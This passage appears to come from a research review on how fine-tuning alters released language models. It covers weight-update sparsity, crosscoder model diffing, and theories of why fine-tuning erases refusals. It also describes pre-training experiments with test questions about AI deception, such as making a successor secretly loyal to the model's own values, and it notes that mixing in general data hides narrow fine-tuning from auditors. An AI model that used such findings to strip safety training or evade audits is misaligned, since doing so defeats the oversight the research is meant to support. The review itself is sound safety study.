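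It is surprising that arithmetic on task vectors works, since a network is far from linear in its weights. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers a partial explanation. When a model receives two task vectors at once, its internal features are close to a sum of the features of two models that each received one. However, *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) notes that the method does not yet produce a merged model as good at each task as a model fine-tuned for that task alone.

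TuCo's method scales the fine-tuning component by running both versions of each layer and blending their outputs, while interpolating weights with λτ blends the weights first and runs one layer. The results can differ because a layer with weights halfway between the two sets needn't produce anything close to the average of the two outputs.

Task vectors have one convenient property for dividing up a model's history. The step from base model to released model and the step from released model to derivative add up exactly to the whole change:

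θ_derivative − θ_base = (θ_released − θ_base) + (θ_derivative − θ_released)

KL divergences don't add up across steps, and neither do the lengths of the steps. A step of length 3 followed by one of length 4 at a right angle ends 5 from the start rather than 7. Measuring by length also gives every weight the same importance, although some affect the output far more than others.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

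How many weights change depends heavily on the kind of training. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning, counting DPO as reinforcement learning, and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. In supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% stayed the same. Most of these comparisons are between stages of a developer's post-training, but one is between the released Llama 3 8B Instruct and a derivative made by preference optimisation, in which 86.5% of the weights had not changed.

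The few changed weights are spread over nearly all the layers. In the matrices tested, the changes have more than 99% of the highest possible rank, so they can alter a matrix's output in almost every direction. LoRA instead adds a low-rank update, which can change every entry of a matrix but can alter its output in only a limited number of directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models matched the originals in 94% of weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, an online method, and scored as well or better on the tests.

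Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, whose steps are coarser for larger numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever the size of the weight. In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues studied newer models and used a tolerance that grows with the size of the weight. They found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36% to 54%, all come from five models derived from the released model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

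In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) tracked the rounding of weights during training in released models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same stored value. One step at a typical learning rate moves a weight by about 0.000003, but the stored value changes only after the weight has moved by about 1/256 of its size. A weight of 0.02 would need about 26 such steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. The small moves accumulate in a more precise copy of the weights kept during training.

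According to Zhu and colleagues, storing the weights in 32 bits removes most of the sparsity without improving performance on the task. A finding that only 20% of the weights changed therefore partly reflects the number format used to store them.

Different runs also change many of the same weights, which rounding can't explain. In one block of the DeepSeek derivatives, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance, even though the runs used different data and methods. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the starting model largely determines where reinforcement learning makes its visible changes.

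The number of weights that change also depends on the training text. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written left about 90% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Fine-tuning a model on documents written by others will therefore probably change nearly all of its weights, even if the job is short.

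Reinforcement learning can still change behaviour substantially when most weights stay the same. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its base model's stored weights, and changes to the other 14% turned a model that continues text into one that works through problems at length.

### Which layers change

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested the common belief that fine-tuning mainly alters the layers near the output, using 240 training runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The runs started from pre-trained models, not released chat models, and the training tasks included further text prediction and sentence comparison. For each run, Billa recorded hidden states for 290 texts at seven depths before and after training, rotated the new states to fit the old ones as closely as possible, and measured the remaining distance.

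In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, the distance grew towards the output. It grew more sharply in some models than in others, with the final layer accounting for 42% of the total change in BERT-base, an older text encoder, and 99% in GPT-2.

The pattern could arise simply because later layers receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer moved by the same proportion of its own weights. In small models where the two main parts of each layer work one after the other, the pattern survived in 10 of 12 cases. In small models where the two parts work side by side from the same input, it survived in only 2 of 8. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion weights, both designs kept the pattern for ordinary text prediction, so the difference may not matter much in larger models.

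Even with equal updates to every layer, differences in hidden states should grow somewhat towards the output, because a late hidden state contains the effects of every change below it. Billa's hidden-state measurements are therefore compatible with the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that changed weights are spread evenly over the layers. A user who sees most of the internal difference in the last few layers can't conclude that the earlier layers are unchanged.

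### Small changes with large effects

For any one prompt, a small enough change in the weights makes only a small change in a model's probabilities, because a network is a continuous function. The trouble is how small "small enough" might be. Nuti and colleagues proved a limit on the distance between the final hidden states of a model and its fine-tuned version. It grows with the fine-tuning component's largest relative size at any depth (not with TuCo itself, which uses only the total), and it contains the factor

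(1 + k)^L

where L is the number of layers and k is the most by which a layer's output can differ for each unit of difference in its input. With k = 1 and 32 layers, the factor exceeds four billion. Real models needn't come anywhere near the limit, but a guarantee this loose excludes almost nothing.

A small change in a model's probabilities can also cause a large change in its behaviour. Suppose a model always picks the most likely next word, and has a 51% probability of opening with a refusal and a 49% probability of opening with help. Shifting two percentage points from refusal to help reverses the choice, and the rest of the answer follows from the opening.

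The result of a comparison also depends on which parts of the model it covers. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the hidden states are fixed and training changes only the final matrix, which turns them into word scores. After one training step, the scores, and therefore the predictions, move approximately in proportion to the difference between the new data and the old. TuCo would still be exactly zero for such a model, because it covers the layers but not the final matrix.

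In Ben Baruch and colleagues' image models, LoRA did nearly as much damage as full fine-tuning, even though it is a lighter form of training. The food models labelled 65.6% of rare-class images correctly after LoRA and 65.7% after full fine-tuning. For the aircraft models, the figures were 39.3% and 35.5%.

Large changes in weights can also have no effect on behaviour. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes many weights but none of the model's answers. Fine-tuning isn't meant to do this, but the example shows that the distance between two models' weights doesn't measure how differently they behave. Changes in weights may still help predict something narrower, such as loss of safety among models fine-tuned in similar ways.

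### Emulated fine-tuning

Output probabilities are closer to behaviour than weights are. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, used them to ask what would happen if a model had the pre-training of a large model and the fine-tuning of a small one. For each possible next token they calculate

log p_new = log p_base,large + (log p_chat,small − log p_base,small) + constant

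The bracket is the change that fine-tuning made in the small model, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. With Llama 2, for example, the difference between the 7-billion-weight chat and base models was added to the 70-billion-weight base model.

One of their illustrations is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model can tell that the answer should be a place but doesn't know which, while the large base model knows the facts but may give his year of birth. The probabilities below are invented:

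| Next token | Small base | Small chat | Chat ÷ base | Large base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 36% | 81% |
| Another city | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 4% | 9% |
| 1955 (his birth year) | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 60% | 10% |

Fine-tuning taught the small model to prefer places to dates, and the large base model supplies the right place.

Mitchell and colleagues tested such combinations in the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, using small models of 7 billion weights and large ones of up to 180 billion. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Enlarging only the pre-trained part mostly made answers more factual, and enlarging only the fine-tuned part mostly made them more helpful. A large base model combined with a small model's fine-tuning gained nearly 70% as much factual accuracy over the small model as a fully fine-tuned large model did.

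This supports the common view that knowledge comes mainly from pre-training and manner mainly from fine-tuning, but the experiments don't fully separate the two. Any fine-tuned model's probabilities equal the base model's probabilities multiplied by some ratio, so the formula can't show that the ratio contains only what fine-tuning taught. The change measured between two 70-billion-weight models also depends on what the larger base model could already do, so "larger fine-tuning" in these experiments includes some of the benefit of larger pre-training.

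The same calculation would work after release. Someone could fine-tune a small released model and apply the resulting change in its probabilities to a larger released model of the same family, without training the larger one.

### Activation differences and crosscoders

The remaining approach is to compare hidden states, also called activations, and try to interpret the differences. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a network that learns from two models at once. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes running both models on the same text and joining their activations into a single list, twice as long. The crosscoder learns to rebuild this list from a small number of active features, which ideally correspond to recognisable concepts. Each feature has one set of weights for rebuilding the earlier model's activations and another for the later model's. If the first set is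 close to zero, the feature appears to be new.

Features that seem specific to the fine-tuned model can be artefacts of the method. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) applies crosscoders to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original training rule, which penalises the total strength of the features, sometimes reduced a feature's base-model component to zero even though the base model had the concept. It could also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. Most of the features that looked specific to the chat model were artefacts of these two kinds. Under a different rule, which keeps only the strongest features and drops the penalty, most of the features that looked chat-specific were genuine. Counting the new features under the original rule would therefore have greatly overestimated what fine-tuning added.

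Crosscoders can compare two models whose layers don't match, which TuCo and task vectors can't do. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. It checks relevant features by strengthening them to see how the model's behaviour changes.

Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's can reveal a lot about narrow fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 derivatives of chat models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on such things as invented facts about baking, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. They ran each derivative and its original on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer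 activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

They then translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the derivative's activations while it answered ordinary requests. In one case they asked a model trained on financial advice for a joke about a barista and a physicist, and it wrote about high-growth stocks. An AI agent that received these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

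Minder and colleagues also compared some of the derivatives with their base models, so the difference included all of the developer's post-training as well as the narrow fine-tuning. The agent did about as well as before. This doesn't show that the short post-release fine-tuning influenced the model more than post-training did, because the strength of a readable trace is a poor measure of influence. Ordinary chat training, which changes how a model responds to almost everything, left little or no trace of this kind. The method detects a constant bias, and narrow data produces one because every example is about the same thing.

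Removing that bias made the derivatives worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests overfitting. Mixing one part web text with ten parts fine-tuning data also made the trace much weaker, and with equal parts the agents could no longer reliably name even the subject. The models still learned the false facts, though less strongly, especially Llama 3.2 1B. A customer who mixes in general data to protect a model's other abilities may also make the fine-tuning much harder for an outside auditor to detect.

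## Theories of why later training can undo earlier training

A short round of fine-tuning can remove a released model's refusals while leaving most of its knowledge intact. Researchers have proposed explanations based on how much data each training stage used, the shape of the error surface around the released weights, and how closely the new training text resembles what the model would have written anyway. Measuring how far the weights moved doesn't explain why the model loses its refusals but keeps most of its knowledge.

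### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls language models elastic, meaning that a fine-tuned model tends to return towards its pre-training behaviour when trained further. The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a coding scheme built on the model can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The average training loss is therefore the average number of bits per token, and training a model amounts to improving a compressor.

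Now suppose that one compressor has to serve three datasets. D₁ is the pre-training text, D₂ is a much smaller alignment set, and D₃ is a still smaller disturbance, such as a customer's fine-tuning data. The compressor does best overall by fitting the mixture, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size, so D₁ dominates. Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns what happens as D₃ grows. With k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, it reads

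dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant". In words, the fit to the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data.

In an invented example, D₁ has 5 trillion tokens, D₂ has 5 billion and D₃ has 50 million, so k is 1,000 and l is 0.01. If the disturbance adds 0.0001 bits per token for D₁, it adds something like 0.1 bits per token for D₂. The hidden constant can matter, though. In the proof it is 1/α², where α describes how unevenly probability is spread over possible texts, so an α of 3 would reduce the 0.1 bits to about 0.01.

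Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, so the soft spring lengthens much more than the stiff one. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in fit to the stretch. The comparison fails in one respect, because a stretched spring shortens by itself when the force stops, whereas a model's weights don't change until someone trains it again.

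### Problems with the theorem

The theorem has a problem with its signs. Ji and colleagues' equation defines the normalised rate γ as a constant minus the number of bits, so a rise means better compression, but their text treats a rise as worse. A short argument shows why this matters. If the model is the best possible compressor for D₁ and D₂ together, a very small change can't alter the total number of bits to first order. Writing L₁ and L₂ for the average bits per token,

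|D₁| · ΔL₁ + |D₂| · ΔL₂ = 0, so ΔL₂ = −k · ΔL₁

The fit to the alignment data does change k times as fast, and this version needs no assumption about how probability is spread. But the two fits change in opposite directions, more like the ends of a seesaw than like two springs. A disturbance that worsens the fit to D₂ by 0.1 bits improves the fit to D₁ by 0.0001 bits. Which fit worsens depends on what D₃ contains. In the theorem's setting, where the three datasets are independent, the fit to D₂ improves slightly, because unrelated text spreads out the model's probabilities and so raises the probability of text that D₁ had made improbable. So the size of the alignment set may explain why alignment is sensitive, but it doesn't follow that every disturbance damages it.

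The theorem also treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, while real training goes through them in order. A released model has just finished training on D₂. If that training ran to completion, D₂'s loss is at a minimum, so a very small change to the model has no first-order effect on it but can have one on D₁'s loss. Order clearly affects the result in practice. A simple mixture would have given Olmo 3's mid-training data very little weight, yet that stage greatly improved the model's mathematics.

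### Ji and colleagues' experiments

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on three successive thirds of a dataset, saved a checkpoint after each, and had the checkpoints answer new prompts. Training the second checkpoint on the first one's answers moves it backwards, and training the first on the second's answers moves it forwards. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the training loss was 0.1589 backwards and 0.2018 forwards. The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, though in the closest one the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

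These losses reflect both difficulty and the natural unpredictability of the text, which sets a minimum loss even for a perfect imitator. If that minimum were 0.15 for the first checkpoint's answers and 0.19 for the second's, most of the Llama gap would come from the texts. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would correct for this. The second checkpoint had also passed through the first one's state during fine-tuning, so it may have been returning to something it had learned recently.

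In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues trained base models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The models with the most positive data scored highest at first, fell fastest and ended lowest, and the decline then levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pre-training (2 to 3 trillion tokens). Ji and colleagues also saw a rebound on film reviews when they used DPO for the second step, and when they trained on negative examples before positive ones.

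The negative examples directly teach the opposite behaviour, so a fall in the score could be ordinary learning rather than a return to pre-training. Larger models, and models with more pre-training, may also learn any new data faster. Ordinary learning less easily explains why the models trained on the largest amount of positive data ended with the lowest scores.

### Tests with training in sequence

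Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, come closest to a published test of elasticity under sequential training. They briefly trained base models to follow instructions, then trained them on safe answers, and then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. Models that they had first made misaligned recovered just as readily when trained on benign data.

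Their explanation doesn't involve the size of the pre-training corpus. Each step of SFT raises the scores of the tokens in the training text and lowers the scores of all tokens in proportion to the probability the model already gives them. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one stock refusal, that refusal takes the largest cut. In the simplest case, with one token per answer and no influence between tokens, the effect of these cuts on safety is proportional to

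R = −s · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) · Σ bⱼ²

where s is the probability of a safe answer, the aᵢ are the shares of the different safe answers, and the bⱼ are the shares of the unsafe ones. Suppose s is 0.9 and the unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. With one stock refusal, R is −0.89. With ten equally common refusals it is only −0.08. Huang and colleagues call R the rebound force. The training text adds a driving force, and if that text is exactly what the model would have written, the two cancel.

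To test this, Huang and colleagues prepared four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to many styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the second stage of training used ordinary Alpaca instructions. These results are consistent with the theory but do not test it directly, because the forces it describes are too complex to measure in a real language model.

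A model also keeps traces of what it learned after its safety score has returned to the starting level. Gemma 2 2B originally gave the safe training answers an average log-probability of −1.376 per token. After 128 steps of safety training and enough unsafe training to cancel their effect on behaviour, the figure was −1.152, and with 1,024 steps it was −1.041. Models with more early training also relearned the behaviour faster. Huang and colleagues point out that a pull towards pre-training can't explain these differences by itself.

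Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for such a pull after release. They fine-tuned two released models on 3,000 harmless examples, choosing either those with the largest gradients or those with middling ones, and measured the KL divergence of each derivative from the base and released models:

| Derivative of | Examples | Divergence from base model | Divergence from released model |
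|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Large-gradient examples moved both models towards their base models, as elasticity would suggest, although the Llama derivative stayed much closer to the released model. But the gradients pointed only weakly towards the base weights, and only in the last layer. Many of these examples also required very short answers, which a chat model rarely gives. Part of the apparent return to pre-training may therefore be a change in answer length and format.

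### The geometric account

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assume that the developer has trained the released model to be optimal for safety. Around an optimum the error surface is level, so the cost of a small change Δ in the weights depends on how sharply the surface curves:

loss of safety ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how much the model's answers to safety prompts change when its parameters move in each direction. A few directions have a large effect and most have almost none.

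If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, it would almost always be harmless. In a model with n weights and d directions in which safety is sensitive to change, a random step puts on average only d/n of its squared length into those directions. With a billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, that is one ten-millionth. Real fine-tuning often reduces safety much more than a random step would, even when the training data is harmless.

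The simplest reason is that fine-tuning isn't random, and some data push the weights straight into the sensitive directions. The distance moved in those directions then grows in proportion to training time t, and the loss of safety grows with t². Springer and colleagues concentrate on a less obvious case, in which the first step avoids the sensitive directions but the path later bends into them. Early in training the weights follow

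θ(t) − θ* = −t · g + (t²/2) · (∇g)g + …

where θ* is the released model, g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, (∇g)g may have one. The distance moved in those directions then grows with t², and the loss of safety with t⁴. A loss of 0.0001 after 10 steps would be 0.0016 after 20 steps and 1 after 100, if the law held that long. An evaluator could easily take that for a sudden collapse. It would also mean that removing the sensitive part of the first gradient gives only temporary protection.

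The intuition behind the fourth-power law is more secure than its proof, which needs a further assumption. The theorem that relates movement to lost safety has an error term that can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. Loss that grows as t⁴ also starts more slowly than the t² growth from direct overlap. The law may therefore explain damage from data that are harmless at first, but direct overlap is the more natural explanation if refusals disappear within the first few steps.

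Springer and colleagues confirmed in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B that a few directions dominate the Fisher matrix, but their experiments didn't test the bending itself. They also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved in those directions. After full fine-tuning, this score distinguished most of the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm, but it missed one set of 100 instruction examples and didn't work reliably for LoRA. Customers can't use the score as a warning before training because it depends on the final change in weights.

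### Why on-policy reinforcement learning forgets less

In on-policy training, a model learns from answers it writes itself as training proceeds. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared on-policy reinforcement learning with SFT on the released model Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. The new tasks were mathematics, science questions and tool use, and they trained dozens of models with different settings. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

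Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to the starting model. In this invented example, a model can answer a question in three ways:

| Answer | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Right, in the model's usual style | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Right, in the teacher's style | 10% | 20% | 100% |

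Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both reach perfect accuracy. Reinforcement learning discards the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions, which gives a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting model. SFT copies the teacher, which gives a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, that reinforcement learning converges to the perfectly accurate solution that diverges least from the starting model.

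They also found that the divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot elsewhere. It accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. In the classifier, the change in weights accounted for only 58%, even after weighting by the Fisher matrix. (The best predictor was the divergence of the earlier model from the later one, whereas the proof concerns the reverse, but in the classifier the reverse did almost as well, at 93%.)

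How much a model forgets seems to depend more on the solution it learns than on the training algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the image classifier SFT labels designed to keep it as close as possible to its starting point, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in four released Llama and Qwen models. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference in most cases. SFT on answers that the original model had already written still caused forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially.

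Chen and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a curve that has two humps, one for old behaviour and one for the new task. SFT stretches the second hump to cover the new examples and takes probability from the first. Reinforcement learning mostly moves the second hump towards the new examples. With only one hump, SFT forgets less. For the same gain on the new task, it loses 0.64 of the overlap with old behaviour, compared with 0.70 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore depends on the model keeping old and new behaviour fairly separate. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar two-hump model and finds that SFT on new data alone eventually reduces the old hump's weight to zero. If old examples make up a share λ of the training data, the old hump keeps a weight of exactly λ.

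Other results complicate the account. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept its earlier skill better than one trained by SFT, even though its outputs had diverged further from the original model's. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B than in Qwen3 14B, probably because the Qwen model's own answers were closer to the demonstrations. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the Qwen model trained by SFT even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. Style may also contribute to forgetting. In the simple classifier that *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses, SFT on entirely correct answers still causes forgetting if the model also learns the style particular to the new task.

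### Where the predictions differ

Elasticity implies that more pre-training makes the same amount of post-training easier to undo. The size of the pre-training corpus has no direct role in the other accounts. Ji and colleagues' TinyLlama results fit elasticity's prediction, but the later checkpoints were also more capable. A better test would compare how quickly each checkpoint learns a new task that neither restores nor reverses its earlier training.

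The theories also differ on what happens to knowledge. If larger datasets protect what a model learns from them, a customer's fine-tuning should hardly change skills from pre-training. If divergence on the new task causes forgetting, those skills are also at risk, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT lowered general benchmark scores. Dataset size could still help to explain why refusals often disappear first.

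Elasticity predicts that fine-tuning on harmless data unrelated to safety will move a model towards its base model. The geometric account predicts that such training will reduce safety if its path bends into sensitive directions, but does not explain why the fine-tuned model should resemble the base model. On the third account, the damage depends on how much the new answers differ from the model's own. Bach and colleagues' results fit elasticity, but also the third account, because examples with large gradients tend to have answers to which the model assigns low probability. To help separate these two explanations, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a released model on the same correct answers, written for one copy in the model's own style and for the other in a style that neither the model nor its base model would use. If the unfamiliar style did more damage without bringing the model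 closer to its base model, elasticity would not easily explain the result.

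## Experiments that change pre-training or fine-tuning while the other stays fixed

To find out how a different corpus, or different example conversations, would have changed a model's behaviour, researchers have to build several models that differ in only one stage of training. Comparing a base model with the released model made from it can't show this. Changing the fine-tuning data takes fairly little compute, but changing the pre-training data means training every model from scratch, so those experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones.

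### Cross-tuning

Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction collections, with three random seeds for each combination. OLMo's developers had previously fine-tuned it on one of these collections, Tulu-2, which consists of curated conversations. T5's developers had used the other, Flan, which turns more than 1,000 language tasks into single questions and answers. The researchers then measured 32 cognitive biases in the twelve resulting models.

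A bias score measures how much a model's average answer changes when the same question is put in two ways. In the test for anchoring, for example, both prompts contain the question of what level of allocation the model chooses, but one begins with the question of whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and is positive if the difference is in the direction expected from the bias.

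The two base models suited the experiment because fine-tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by what one already believes, fine-tuning had moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. Most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive, whichever instructions they were fine-tuned on. If the instructions had caused the difference, swapping them should have reversed the signs.

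To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and checked which models lay close together. They used the silhouette score, among other measures. For one model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its own group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a grouping is the average of s over all the models. It is close to 1 for tight groups that lie far apart, and close to 0 if the grouping explains almost nothing.

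| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by base model scored as high as k-means, an algorithm that looks for groups without labels. Grouping by fine-tuning data did not score significantly better than chance. When Itzhak and colleagues used 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, grouping by fine-tuning data did score significantly better than chance, but grouping by base model still scored higher (0.066 compared with 0.034).

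They conclude that pre-training is the main source of these biases and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments. The distances between models support a weaker claim. Two models with the same base are about 11% closer than two with different bases, and sharing fine-tuning data makes two models about 4% closer. Most of the distance remains in both cases, and some of it comes from differences in random seed.

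The design also favours finding a strong influence from the base model. T5-11B and OLMo-7B differ in size and architecture as well as in their corpora, and any of these differences could explain why the models group by base. LoRA and the much reduced Flan collection probably weakened the fine-tuning. A replication addresses part of this by using versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fully fine-tuned, either on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of conversations. These models also grouped mainly by base. But all three collections are for training general instruction-following, and neither experiment used fine-tuning data designed to reverse a bias.

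The base models' belief bias scores were close to zero, and the large gap between the models appeared only after fine-tuning, so something in each base model determined which way fine-tuning changed its score. If the experiment counted "no fine-tuning" as a third dataset, much of the apparent effect of the base model would become an interaction between pre-training and fine-tuning.

The result may not hold for models with heavier post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on Psych-201, a large collection of psychology experiments. Each new generation of base models matches human behaviour better, but post-training worsens the match, and does so more in newer generations. The match worsens most in experiments on reasoning and language. One explanation in the paper is that base models pick up human heuristics and biases,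 which training for correct reasoning then overwrites. Neither Tulu-2 nor Flan includes that kind of training on the scale now usual.

### Adding text about AI to the corpus

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pre-training corpus and kept post-training the same in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested whether a model trained on a lot of text about badly behaved AI will behave badly when told that it is an AI.

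One experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on about 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The first model had the ordinary corpus. The second had the same corpus with documents about AI removed, using a list of telltale words that flagged 9.3% of the pre-training text. The third and fourth had the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

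The test had 4,174 questions, each offering two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, interviews and textbook chapters on AI safety. For each question based on an article, about 2,800 of the synthetic documents covered a similar situation. None of the synthetic documents were based on the textbook questions, so Tice and colleagues could use those questions to check whether the effect extended beyond situations the model had read about.

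All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO. The table shows the share of article questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the models were also given a system prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pre-training corpus | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the prompt |
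|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

On the textbook questions, the base model chose badly 40% of the time with or without the documents about badly behaved AI. The documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate to 6%.

Post-training narrowed the gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples from 36 percentage points to 22 (24 with the prompt). More than half of the gap remained, but the post-training wasn't aimed at closing it. Its safety examples mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or toxic material, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch also explains why the model with good examples became slightly worse after post-training.

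Every model had the same post-training, so the experiment shows whether the effects of differences in the corpus persist after it, but not which stage has the larger effect. Tice and colleagues also tested some existing models, including Ai2's OLMo 2 7B, which was trained on none of these synthetic documents. It chose badly on 17% of the questions without a system prompt and on 8% with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt. Its corpus and post-training both differ from those in the experiment, so it isn't clear which explains the low rates, but the result shows that a model can have a low rate without such documents.

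The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI behaved worst of the four before post-training, but better than the ordinary model afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. However, its rate of bad behaviour had already dropped sharply early in mid-training, while the share of those documents stayed the same, and they found no obvious explanation for that drop. With only one training run per corpus, the result could be due to chance.

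Adding the same kind of text late gave a different result. In further runs, the synthetic documents appeared only during mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end:

| Synthetic documents | When added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI | Mid-training only | 6% | 24% |
| Well-behaved AI | Very end | 1% | 15% |
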